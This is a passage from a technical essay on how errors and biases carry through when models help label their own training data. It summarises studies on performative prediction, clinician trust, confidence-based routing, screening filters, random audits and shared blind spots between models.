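These loops are examples of what Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe as predictions that influence their own target. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, for example, it makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model fits an example Z. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

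$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. In the numerical loop with b = 0 and a pull below 1, the stable point is h. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Its stable point is μ/(1 − ε), where μ is the effect that would exist without the prediction and ε is the prediction's influence. Here ε plays the same role as α in b/(1 − α).

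They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In this condition, ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (not the correlation between votes), and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Each retraining then shrinks the distance between any two starting models to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For a model that predicts one number under squared error, γ equals β and ε equals the pull α, so the condition becomes α < 1. In a simulation of loan applicants who adjusted their financial details to suit the bank's model, retraining settled within a few rounds when they adjusted little and diverged when they adjusted a lot.

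The guarantee requires that small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that stable points may not exist when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold.

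Annotators usually move toward a model's suggestion, so the loop can settle on more than one answer. If most panels approve "crow" when the model suggests "crow", and most approve "raven" when it suggests "raven", both answers are stable for a model that outputs the most common label. The loop then keeps whichever of the two the first model gave.

A team can check whether its model has reached a stable point by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. But a stable model is not necessarily the best one available (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

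*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) applies the theory to people whose assisted answers train the next model. It compares the quality of those answers with that of the model that made the suggestions. The next model is better if people improve on the current model's answers and worse if they make them worse. Quality stops changing when the assisted answers are as good as the model's own. This may happen at several levels of quality, and a company that scores its model only against assisted answers can't tell whether it has reached a good one.

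To estimate this relationship, they recruited 1,408 people to solve puzzles that involve packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Six groups saw suggestions from models that achieved between 72% and 92% of the best possible value. People achieved 90.9% without suggestions, 89.4% with the weakest model and 92.6% with the strongest. A 20-point improvement in the model raised the quality of people's answers by only about 3 points. Because the model's quality affects people's answers so weakly, the loop would settle quickly, at around 92%.

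This is encouraging, but participants could see the value of their own solution and the model's, whereas annotators judging a chatbot's reply cannot see such values. Sühr and colleagues also did not run successive rounds, and they trained the models on optimal solutions, not participants' answers.

### A mixture of visible and hidden errors

Real models make many kinds of error, and each kind can have its own carry-through rate. Suppose a model is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 items. Of these errors, 800 are fairly visible, with q = 0.3, and 200 look right to almost everyone, with q = 0.98. The second rate could be this high because reviewers tend to stop inspecting items that the system has not flagged as uncertain, a risk that *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes.

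Assume that each new model repeats the errors left in the labels, adds no others, and labels a new batch with the same mix of items. After t rounds, the expected number of errors is

$$800 \times 0.3^t + 200 \times 0.98^t$$

| Rounds completed | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total | Share that the next review will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 1 | 240 | 196 | 436 | 61% |
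| 2 | 72 | 192 | 264 | 79% |
| 3 | 22 | 188 | 210 | 91% |
| 5 | 2 | 181 | 183 | 97% |

The model has improved a great deal, but 99% of its remaining errors are hidden. At the next review, annotators would correct about five labels in 10,000, which suggests an error rate of 0.05%, although the true rate is 1.8%. A manager who saw only the corrections might conclude that review was no longer worth paying for.

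The result depends on how the model learns. If it outputs the most common label for each kind of item, and each kind has its own q, all 800 visible errors disappear after one round and all 200 hidden ones stay permanently.

New errors change the result more. Suppose the model again repeats the errors left in the labels, but each round of training also adds 40 visible errors and 10 hidden ones, the same four-to-one ratio as at the start. Annotators reduce the visible errors to about 57. The hidden errors climb toward 500, the level at which the 2% that annotators catch each round equals the 10 that training adds. The total falls from 1,000 to about 287 after four rounds, then rises slowly toward 557.

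## Experiments with repeated retraining

The calculations so far use invented inputs. Several research teams have run the cycle on datasets and measured the changes from round to round, though they nearly always used a simple rule to simulate the people who see the model's output.

### A model that labels part of the next dataset

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) covered the widest range of tasks. Their first model learns only from human labels. Each round then adds m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The k examples represent photographs that people post with the model's tag unchanged, so the pull is 1 on those examples and 0 on the m human-labelled ones.

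They follow one statistic at a time, such as the share of people in a set of photographs whom the labels describe as female. A training method is consistently calibrated if its models reproduce this statistic, on average, to within a small gap δ of its value in the training data:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{\text{training labels}}-\phi_{\text{model's labels}}\big]\right|\le\delta$$

Here φ is the statistic, and the average is over repeated draws of the data and repeated training. The condition must hold for any labels in the data, because feedback will change them. It does not require accuracy on individual items. For example, a model that labels ten women as men and ten men as women leaves the share of women unchanged.

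If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, the statistic in the model's output can never drift from its original human value by more than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If 1,000 of every 5,000 new labels are human and each round of training shifts the share by at most 2 percentage points, the total drift stays within 10 points however many rounds follow. If half the new labels are human, the limit is 4 points. Each limit is the 2-point shift multiplied by 1/(1 − α), the same factor as in the numerical loop, where α is here the fraction of new labels that come from the model.

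The size of δ depends heavily on how the model chooses its answers. In the doctor-and-nurse example, sampling keeps the share of "nurse" labels at two-thirds. If a model that always picks the likelier label supplies 80% of the new labels, about 93% of the new labels are "nurse" (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 67%), and the dataset drifts toward that share. However, sampling is less accurate when nothing in the picture distinguishes the two jobs. The sampling model is then right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that always picks the likelier label, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will prefer the model that amplifies the majority.

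Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. They retrained the models and used the labels that came with each dataset as the "human" labels, but they simulated people's use of them. No person saw a prediction or had the chance to reject it.

The image-classification test used CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million small pictures generated by another model. The researchers rebalanced it so that half the pictures were dogs, nine times as many as any other class. They began with 50,000 pictures, added 5,000 per round and trained a new classifier from scratch each time. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 when it labelled half. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this stability to the classifiers fitting their training labels almost perfectly. Such classifiers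 label pictures they can't tell apart in roughly the same proportions as in their training data, so they behave like samplers even though they output a single answer for each picture.

Accuracy rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points over the same rounds because the dataset had grown tenfold. The growing dataset had also limited the bias toward dogs, which increased more when the researchers trained each new model on a random 50,000 of the accumulated pictures.

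The results were worse in the second test, visual role labelling, in which a model names the activity in a photograph and the people and objects taking part. The researchers looked at activities for which the dataset labels 60–80% of the people as female, with an average of about 70%. Before any feedback, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. They started with 20,000 photographs and added 5,000 per round. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photographs and 95% when it labelled half. For activities in which the dataset labels only 20–40% of the people as female, the model's figure fell below 10%.

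The bound gave no protection here, because a δ of 20 points multiplied by 5, or even by 2, exceeds the 30 points available. Most of the damage came before the loop began, with ordinary training adding 20 points and feedback another five to seven. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can exaggerate a majority than that feedback does so dramatically, although feedback could add at most 10 points to a statistic that started at 90%.

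The third test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, fine-tuned to complete sentences from a collection chosen for its range of toxicity. The first round had 20,000 sentences, and each later round added 5,000, including 4,000 that the model had completed. Some models used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more probable candidates, and others used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole.

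After 13 rounds, the share of toxic completions was unchanged at 14.5% with sampling but had fallen from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search. The fall was still amplification, because the first model's share was already below the 23% of original sentences that were toxic, and retraining moved it further away. The clearest difference was in repetitive text, which the researchers tracked by counting quotation marks. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, past the predicted bound. The bound relies on an estimate of δ from the first model, and later models were not guaranteed to do as well.

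They then stabilised beam search by deliberately overfitting the model. After five times as many passes through the training data, it reproduced its examples closely, and the final count of quotation marks dropped from 5.7 to 0.8. But its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 32 to 599 on unseen text. A quarter of the five-word sequences it generated appeared in the training data, compared with 11% for ordinary beam search and 2% for sampling. The result supports the theory about calibration, but sampling achieved similar stability without this damage.

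### Clinicians who trust a model

The people in those experiments either ignored the model or copied it. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) gave their simulated clinicians an adjustable level of trust in the model.

The model predicts which patients in intensive care will die. If it wrongly predicts death and the clinician believes it, the patient may receive palliative care, die as a result, and be recorded as a death in the data used to train the next model. Only false alarms feed back in this way, because a patient whom treatment can't save will die even if the model predicts survival. This is more extreme than annotation because the prediction changes the patient's outcome as well as the record, but the effect on the training data is the same as when an annotator approves a wrong label.

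The study trained and updated actual models on real records of 31,269 stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. The clinicians were simulated by a line of code that changed "survived" to "died" on a false alarm with probability γ, the level of trust. For false alarms, γ corresponds to the wrong-approval rate p.

Among 1,000 patients, 900 would survive and 100 would die. In the first step, a model with a false positive rate of 20% raises a false alarm for 180 of the 900. With full trust, all 180 become recorded deaths, more than the 100 real ones. With trust of 0.5, 90 of the 180 become recorded deaths.

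When clinicians fully trusted the model, its false positive rate kept rising as the updates continued. Adam and colleagues found that constant trust levels from 0.5 to 0.9 slowed the rise considerably. Varying the clinicians' own false positive rate from 1% to 20% made little difference by comparison.

They also let trust respond to performance by setting it to one minus the model's false positive rate on the original, uncorrupted patients. This slowed the loop for an XGBoost model but not for a random forest. The random forest's cutoff for predicting death rose quickly on the new data, so it raised fewer false alarms on the old patients and the simulated clinicians trusted it more. A hospital that judged its model on a fixed set of old cases could be falsely reassured in the same way.

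The usual measures also failed to show the problem. After every update, the researchers reset the model's cutoff to bring its false positive rate back to 20% according to the records. Since the records counted many false alarms as correct, the model could meet this target while its false positive rate on clean test patients rose. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who dies above a random patient who survives. In logistic regression, a simple linear model, it stayed level because the ranking barely changed, even though the cutoff had moved lower.

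Old, clean records offered some protection. Among XGBoost models that started with a false positive rate of 5% and kept a fixed cutoff, those first trained on 100 patients reached 25.4% after 40 new records, while those first trained on 1,000 were at 5.1% after 440. Adjusting the model on the latest batch alone was the worst way to update it. Refitting on only the past year's data also did badly, although earlier work on the same hospital's records had recommended it for keeping up with changes in practice.

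### Which errors the next model learns

In a second set of simulations, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) mostly assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. One comparison varied the chance that a false alarm becomes a label, which corresponds to the carry-through rate q. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, and half of its false alarms became labels. The other had a rate of 10%, and all of its false alarms became labels. The first update included about the same number of wrong labels in both cases, but the second model deteriorated considerably more.

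The difference lay in which errors survived. A stricter cutoff removes only the false alarms about which the model was least sure, so its confident mistakes still enter the records. The simulated reviewer corrected half of all false alarms at random, so it was as likely to correct confident mistakes as doubtful ones. That is a hopeful result for human review, but real reviewers don't choose at random. The annotators in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most rule errors. If a model's confident mistakes are also the persuasive ones, real reviewers will correct far fewer of them than the simulated reviewer did.

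Adam and colleagues also compared neural networks of different sizes. When the initial false positive rate was 20%, larger networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression, because they had the capacity to fit the wrong labels. At 10%, size made no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard methods of preventing overfitting, slowed the decline substantially.

This seems to contradict the language experiment, where overfitting fixed the problem, but the errors likely had different origins. Beam search exaggerated a pattern that was much weaker in the data, so fitting the data more closely helped. The hospital labels were themselves wrong, all in the same direction, so a model that fitted them closely learned the mistake. In the formula e′ = αe + b, overfitting can reduce b, the error that training adds, but it makes the model reproduce αe, the error already in the labels,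 more closely.

On a dataset for predicting people's income, models updated after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new records showed no significant difference in final performance, as long as they kept all the old data. When they trained on a moving window that dropped old records, frequent updates did more harm than infrequent ones.

The researchers then tried to find the corrupted labels automatically, with methods that estimate whether each training example helps or hurts the model. On the income data, these methods found randomly scattered errors better than chance, but were less effective at finding errors that came from the model's own predictions. On credit-risk data, no method found the model's errors better than chance. These errors are harder to find because a model tends to make the same mistake on all similar examples, so none stands out the way a random error does. On the hospital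 data, the best approach was to discard every new record for which the model had predicted death, but this also removed most of the new information about patients who die.

Adam and colleagues point out that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model on new patients but hides its predictions from staff, can't reveal a feedback loop, because predictions that nobody sees can't change the records. They also cite a rare analysis of a loop outside the laboratory. In 2020, Malik found that the price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high. The analysis covered real buyers and sellers, but it was retrospective and nobody controlled who saw an estimate.

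### Applicants who adapt to the model

In all of these simulations, the model has no effect on which new cases arrive. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, drop that assumption. They consider decisions such as college admission, where applicants learn what the current model rewards and prepare accordingly. The preparation is genuine and makes some of them better qualified. Each year, the college adds K human-labelled examples to its training data, along with N previous applicants labelled by the model's own decisions.

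Suppose the training data contain two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants prepare well enough to be accepted, and the model labels all four "qualified", although only three truly are. Adding these four and two more human-labelled people, one of them qualified, raises the share labelled qualified from 50% to 70% in the next training set. Applicants then need less preparation for the next model to accept them, and the cycle repeats.

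Xie and Zhang proved that the acceptance rate rises every round for models that fit their training data perfectly. If K is small enough relative to N, the rate approaches 100%. Under some conditions, the true share of qualified applicants falls at the same time because applicants have less reason to improve. The gap between acceptance and qualification then widens every round if human labels are accurate or too generous. If the labels are too harsh, the two biases partly cancel and the gap narrows, at least at first.

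Their experiments used 100 human labels (m) and 2,000 model labels (k) per round, for 15 rounds. Acceptance rose throughout, both on artificial data and on data modelled on German credit records. The multiplier (m + k)/m in Taori and Hashimoto's bound would be 21, but the bound doesn't strictly apply because it assumes that feedback changes only the labels, and these applicants also change their own characteristics.

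Having the model sample its labels also stabilised this loop. If the model gives an applicant a 60% chance of being qualified, it labels the applicant "qualified" with probability 0.6 instead of always. But this preserves any bias in the human labels. When those labels underrated one of two otherwise identical groups, sampling kept that group's disadvantage constant from round to round. The experiments actually trained models, but they simulated the applicants' behaviour with a formula and drew the human labels from a probability distribution. Nobody reviewed the model's labels, so the results apply to a loop in which most of the data gets no human check.

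### Language models and human reviewers

Recent work on language models comes closer to ordinary annotation, but each study leaves out part of the cycle. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model learns from clinicians' corrections of its drafts. It first analyses 30,000 real encounters from a product that drafts medical notes, and estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input does not support, such as a test result that only the clinician had seen.

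Such an edit can be correct and still be a bad training example, because a model that learns to produce the edited note from the original input learns to write down test results it has never received. To test this, the researchers had three small language models draft summaries of hospital stays from 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 then simulated the edits, using the clinicians' own summaries as a guide. Fine-tuning on the edited text brought the models' drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase. The fine-tuned models did not then draft summaries for further rounds of editing.

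Here the human made a good correction and the model still learned something false from it, which is different from a human approving a wrong suggestion. Formulas based on pull alone don't account for this failure, because in them a correction always moves the next model toward the human judgment.

Theory about many rounds of retraining has advanced further than experiments with people. Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single model gradually aligns with people's preferences if it repeatedly retrains on the outputs they select. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models also train on each other's output, as an image generator and a captioning model might. More selection by people can then leave a model less aligned with its own users, because the resulting change passes through the other model and comes back altered.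 The paper's experiments showed the same reversal, but they used a mathematical reward function in place of people to select the outputs.

Studies with real reviewers usually stop before retraining. Schroeder and colleagues measured how much GPT-4's suggestions influenced annotators but did not train a new model on the labels. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising a model's draft. The drafts were mostly accurate, though the doctors sometimes relied on them too readily. This study did not retrain a model on the answers either.

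*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained successive generations of a model on model-written text. In a review separate from the retraining, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, four versions for each of 25 patients, without knowing which generation had written each one. The researchers used the amount of editing to measure each generation's quality.

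Errors can also pass from one model to another without any retraining. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), one model inserted overstated diagnoses into clinical notes, and other models then read the notes. About 14% of insertions of 7–12 words carried over. The two reading models that were most accurate on the original notes passed on the most insertions, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to false statements in its input.

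No published experiment appears to have tested the whole loop under controlled conditions, with real annotators who see a language model's suggestions, a model that retrains on their labels, and several rounds of both. ImageInWords did all of this in production but had no comparison group writing without drafts, so its data can't show how many of the model's errors the annotators passed on. The German tweet study retrained a small classifier on each student's answers while the student was still working, and covered only one round of these updates. A controlled test would start two groups from the same first model, hide the suggestions from one, and score both groups' models against independent labels after every round.

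## Errors that never reach a human reviewer

Reviewers can correct only the items they see. Few teams can have people check every label, so many let a model help decide which items to review. This selection can create a feedback loop even when reviewers are careful and no suggestion influences them. An error that nobody reviews goes straight into the training data, so its carry-through rate is 1.

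### Accepting the labels a model is confident about

A team can save labour by accepting the model's label when its confidence is above a threshold and sending the other items to people. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes this as the eventual goal for judging whether documents are relevant to a search.

For their fact-checking task, Jain and colleagues ran their model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. They accepted verdicts with a confidence above 0.62 and used the majority vote of unassisted human raters for the remaining sentences.

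The model alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, and the human majority judged 80.6% correctly. Routing raised accuracy to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain over the model alone. The team chose the threshold from those that worked best on these same sentences, which could have inflated the result, but accuracy was 90.3% when raters with more practice later repeated the task.

The paper reports percentages. The error counts below are computed from them, so they are approximate.

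| Model's confidence | Sentences | Model's errors | Errors after routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 (no person checks) | 1,638 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.62 or below (people decide) | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| Total | 1,918 | 236 | 205 |

The model was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, but more than half of its errors were among the other sentences, because there were nearly six times as many of them. Even if the reviewers had made no mistakes, 125 errors would have remained and accuracy would have been 93.5%.

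Sending every sentence to the same raters would have made the labels worse. The figures imply that their majority vote was wrong on about 292 of the 1,638 confident sentences, more than twice as many as the model. Routing is therefore a sensible way to get accurate labels once. The difficulty arises if a team trains the next model on them, which Jain and colleagues did not do. Let u be the share of the model's errors that nobody sees, and r the carry-through rate for the rest. The overall carry-through rate is then

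$$q = u + (1-u)\,r$$

Here u is 0.53, so more than half of the model's errors would enter the training data even with perfect reviewers (r = 0). When the model is confidently wrong about a whole kind of sentence, the new labels don't correct those errors.

Whether an error reaches a reviewer also depends on how the team measures confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. A team that relies on a model's confidence in its own answers may therefore send too few items to human reviewers. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence.

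### When a model learns from its own confident labels

Training on accepted labels is a form of self-training, an older method in which a model labels new examples and learns from its own answers. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) studies the method's characteristic failure, confirmation bias, in which the model fits its own wrong labels, grows more confident in them and then resists change.

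Arazo and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 4,000 of them. Plain self-training, in which the model learns from labels it predicted itself, gave an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages extreme confidence, cut the rate to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels, blending alone left an error rate of 32.1%. Only about one image in each batch of 100 then had a human label, so the researchers set a minimum number of human-labelled images per batch, which reduced the model's bias toward its own wrong labels.

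With language models, a common version has the model answer a question many times and rewards the answer it gives most often. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect of one round. If a share p of the model's answers agree with the most common one, training that fully optimises this reward raises the share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

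where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. In other words, each round multiplies the odds of the popular answer by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Suppose the factor is 2 and a fact-checking model gives the same wrong verdict on a sentence in 60% of its runs. With a threshold of 0.62, a person would check that sentence. After one round of training the share is 75%, so nobody would check it, and after three rounds it is 92%. Real training steps also raise the share, but by less. For two competing answers, *Co-RL* (2026) proves that the answer the model already gives more than half the time gains ground, whether or not it is correct.

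These errors are most likely on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the most common answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder.

He and colleagues also trained a small language model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On a much larger set of problems, rewarding the majority answer at first worked as well as rewarding the correct one. Later, the model's answers became more consistent while its accuracy fell.

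These early gains are real and can occur even when the rewarded answers are wrong. In another test, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, and describes it as unsettled when training without labels works.

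Sending only low-confidence answers to human reviewers works only while high confidence remains a good sign that an answer is right. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small language model answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the cycle for five rounds. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A team that accepted those 120 answers without review would have let in 16 errors at the start and 24 after five rounds.

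Training on only the more confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than training on a random half, though the researchers ran this comparison only once. They traced most of the growth in confidence to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling method that leaves out unlikely words. They could largely correct the general overconfidence without any labels by rescaling the model's probabilities. But rescaling can't in general restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which routing depends on.

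Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar decline when language models repeatedly revised their answers using their own feedback. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened, and high-confidence answers became less accurate. Recalibrating after every revision narrowed the gap more than recalibrating once.

### Dropping items the model calls irrelevant

When most items are irrelevant, a team can use a model to filter them out and have people label only the rest. People can correct an item the model wrongly kept, but they never see one it wrongly dropped. If the team trains the next filter on these labels, its relevant examples all come from kinds of item the current filter already recognises. If the team also records the dropped items as irrelevant, the next filter learns to reject more firmly the kinds that the current one wrongly dropped.

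Hiding the model's labels from reviewers does not prevent errors from escaping review. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes a search evaluation. In one part of it, assessors never saw the model's labels, but a filter had already removed 38% of the passages.

Literature reviews, in which researchers screen large numbers of abstracts, provide some measurements of these errors. *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (Lee and Kim, 2026) used the language model Claude Sonnet 5, which excluded 339 of 436 records without anyone confirming its decisions. Lee and Kim later re-screened a random 100 of the 339 and found two wrong exclusions. They added one of these studies to the review, which covered 48 studies in the end. An error rate of 2% implies about five more wrong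 exclusions among the 239 records that nobody re-read. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so there could be about 17. In a second search, a sample of 100 exclusions contained no errors.

A small error rate can still mean many lost items if many are discarded. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 screen 43,480 articles on opioid policy. It excluded 41,742, which saved an estimated 30 working days. A random check of 100 exclusions found no errors, which put the upper confidence limit on the error rate at 4%. But 4% of the exclusions is about 1,670 articles, and people found only 608 relevant articles among those GPT-4 had kept. If the error rate were 1%, GPT-4 would have excluded 417 relevant articles and kept only 59% of the relevant ones. If a check of 2,000 exclusions had found no errors,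 the upper limit would allow about 80 lost articles.

The filter may have done much better than these limits, but other filters have not. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* tested two language models on abstracts that people had already screened. One model found 67.5% of the eligible studies and the other 80%, so the reviewers kept people involved in the decisions.

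Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a case call a check of the discard pile an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from the professional association ACEDS, notes that these tests are supplementing or replacing direct estimates of how many relevant documents a search found. Elusion tests are easier to run when relevant documents are rare, but the opioid example shows why their result needs to be multiplied by the size of the discard pile.

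### Checking only disagreements

A team can look for mistakes in existing labels by comparing each label with a model's prediction and sending only the mismatches to an expert. This catches the annotator's mistakes when the model is right or when it is wrong in a different way. It misses every item on which the annotator and the model give the same wrong answer.

Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) argue that if annotators and a model consistently misinterpret the same kind of item, their labels agree and the error goes unnoticed. Their paper, *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, studies an industrial programme whose annotators rated search results for music, video and mobile apps, but it does not measure how often such errors occur. The researchers also warn against relying on the model's confidence to find them, because biased training data can make a model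 confident and wrong.

The check is even weaker if the annotators saw that model's suggestions. When they approve a wrong suggestion, their label matches the model's answer, so comparing the two can't reveal the error. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, of which annotators correct 60 and approve 40. The expert receives the 60 items that are already right and never sees the other 40, so 40% of the model's errors remain in the labels with or without the check.

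Peters and colleagues instead predicted errors from other signs, such as an annotator's recent error rate and the time spent on a task. They used 42,611 tasks that experts had audited. The predictions were moderately good, with an AUC of 0.65–0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Auditing the music tasks with the highest predicted risk made finding errors about 40% more efficient.

Selective checking also makes it harder to evaluate tools that look for wrong labels. *ActiveAED* (Weber and Plank, 2023) tested a method that repeatedly sends the 50 most suspicious labels for correction and then updates its ranking. The method was scored by average precision, which is high when real errors come first in the ranking. The method scored 87–99% on three datasets with manually corrected labels, but only 37% and 33% on two others. For those two, people had looked for errors only among labels that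 an automatic filter had flagged, and Weber and Plank suspect that this explains the low scores. Any real error that the method found but the filter had missed would count as a false alarm.

### What a random audit finds

A random sample of the items that people would otherwise never see is as likely to include a confident error as any other item. In the fact-checking example, 125 errors among 1,638 accepted sentences is a rate of 7.6%. An audit of 200 of these sentences would be expected to find

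$$200 \times 0.076 \approx 15 \text{ errors}$$

Because of chance, the number of errors found would usually fall between about 8 and 23. A team that found 15 could estimate the error rate at between 4.6% and 12%, or roughly 75 to 197 errors among all the accepted sentences. Correcting those 15 would still leave about 110 in the training data, so the team would also need to change the threshold or send people more of the kinds of sentences that the audit had shown to be unreliable.

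An audit of this size can miss a rare kind of error. If 16 of the 1,638 sentences shared the same mistake, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about one time in eight.

The auditors also have to be more accurate than ordinary raters. The human majority was wrong on about 18% of the accepted sentences, or 36 in a sample of 200, so if ordinary raters did the audit, most of the apparent model errors would be their own. Auditors need to work without seeing the model's verdict. If they saw it and approved half of its errors, they would find only seven or eight of the 15 and underestimate the model's error rate by about half.

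## When the assisting model and the trained model share blind spots

A team can try to weaken the feedback loop by taking suggestions from a different model, perhaps another company's, instead of the trained model's previous version. If the trained model labels young ravens as crows but the other model suggests "raven", an annotator who simply approves the suggestion will correct the mistake. How much this helps depends on how often the other model also suggests "crow".

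Suppose the trained model mislabels 100 of 1,000 items, and 70% of the assistant's wrong suggestions end up in the final labels (q = 0.7). If the same model is the assistant, 70 final labels repeat its errors. If a different assistant makes the same error on 10 of those 100 items, the number falls to 7. If it makes the same error on 60 of them, the number is 42, and the team loses more than half the benefit of using a different assistant.

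The different assistant also makes its own errors. If it errs on 100 items, about 70 wrong labels still enter the training data, and if the next model learns them, it replaces its old errors with the assistant's. If the team never updates the assistant, about 70 wrong labels return every round, whereas a model that assisted itself would be down to 49 in the second round.

For numerical labels, if the outside assistant's error is a, the trained model's error is αa + b, where b is again the fresh error from training. In the earlier example, with a pull of 0.8 and a fresh error of 1 point per round, a model that assisted itself ended up 5 points off. An outside assistant that scores this kind of reply correctly reduces the error to 1 point, but one that scores it 5 points too high leaves the error at 5.

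### Measuring shared errors

Two models can err on the same items and still give different answers. The share of the trained model's errors that the assistant repeats is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{assistant wrong} \mid \text{trained model wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

An assistant that errs on 80 of the 100 items, and gives the same wrong answer as the trained model on three-quarters of those, repeats 60 of the trained model's errors. One that errs on 20 and gives the same wrong answer on half of them repeats 10. With yes-or-no labels, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. If there are more options, the assistant may give a different wrong answer, which can still make the label wrong but doesn't confirm the trained model's answer.

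Raw agreement is a poor guide because two accurate models agree on most items just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure for multiple-choice questions that corrects for this. Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that two models give to option o, and D the set of questions. The observed agreement is

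$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and K the number of options in a question. Independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options would agree at the rate

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{1}{K_x-1}$$

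The similarity of the two models is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that is possible:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose the 1,000 items have four options each, both models are 90% accurate, and each puts all its probability on one answer. Chance agreement is then 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813.

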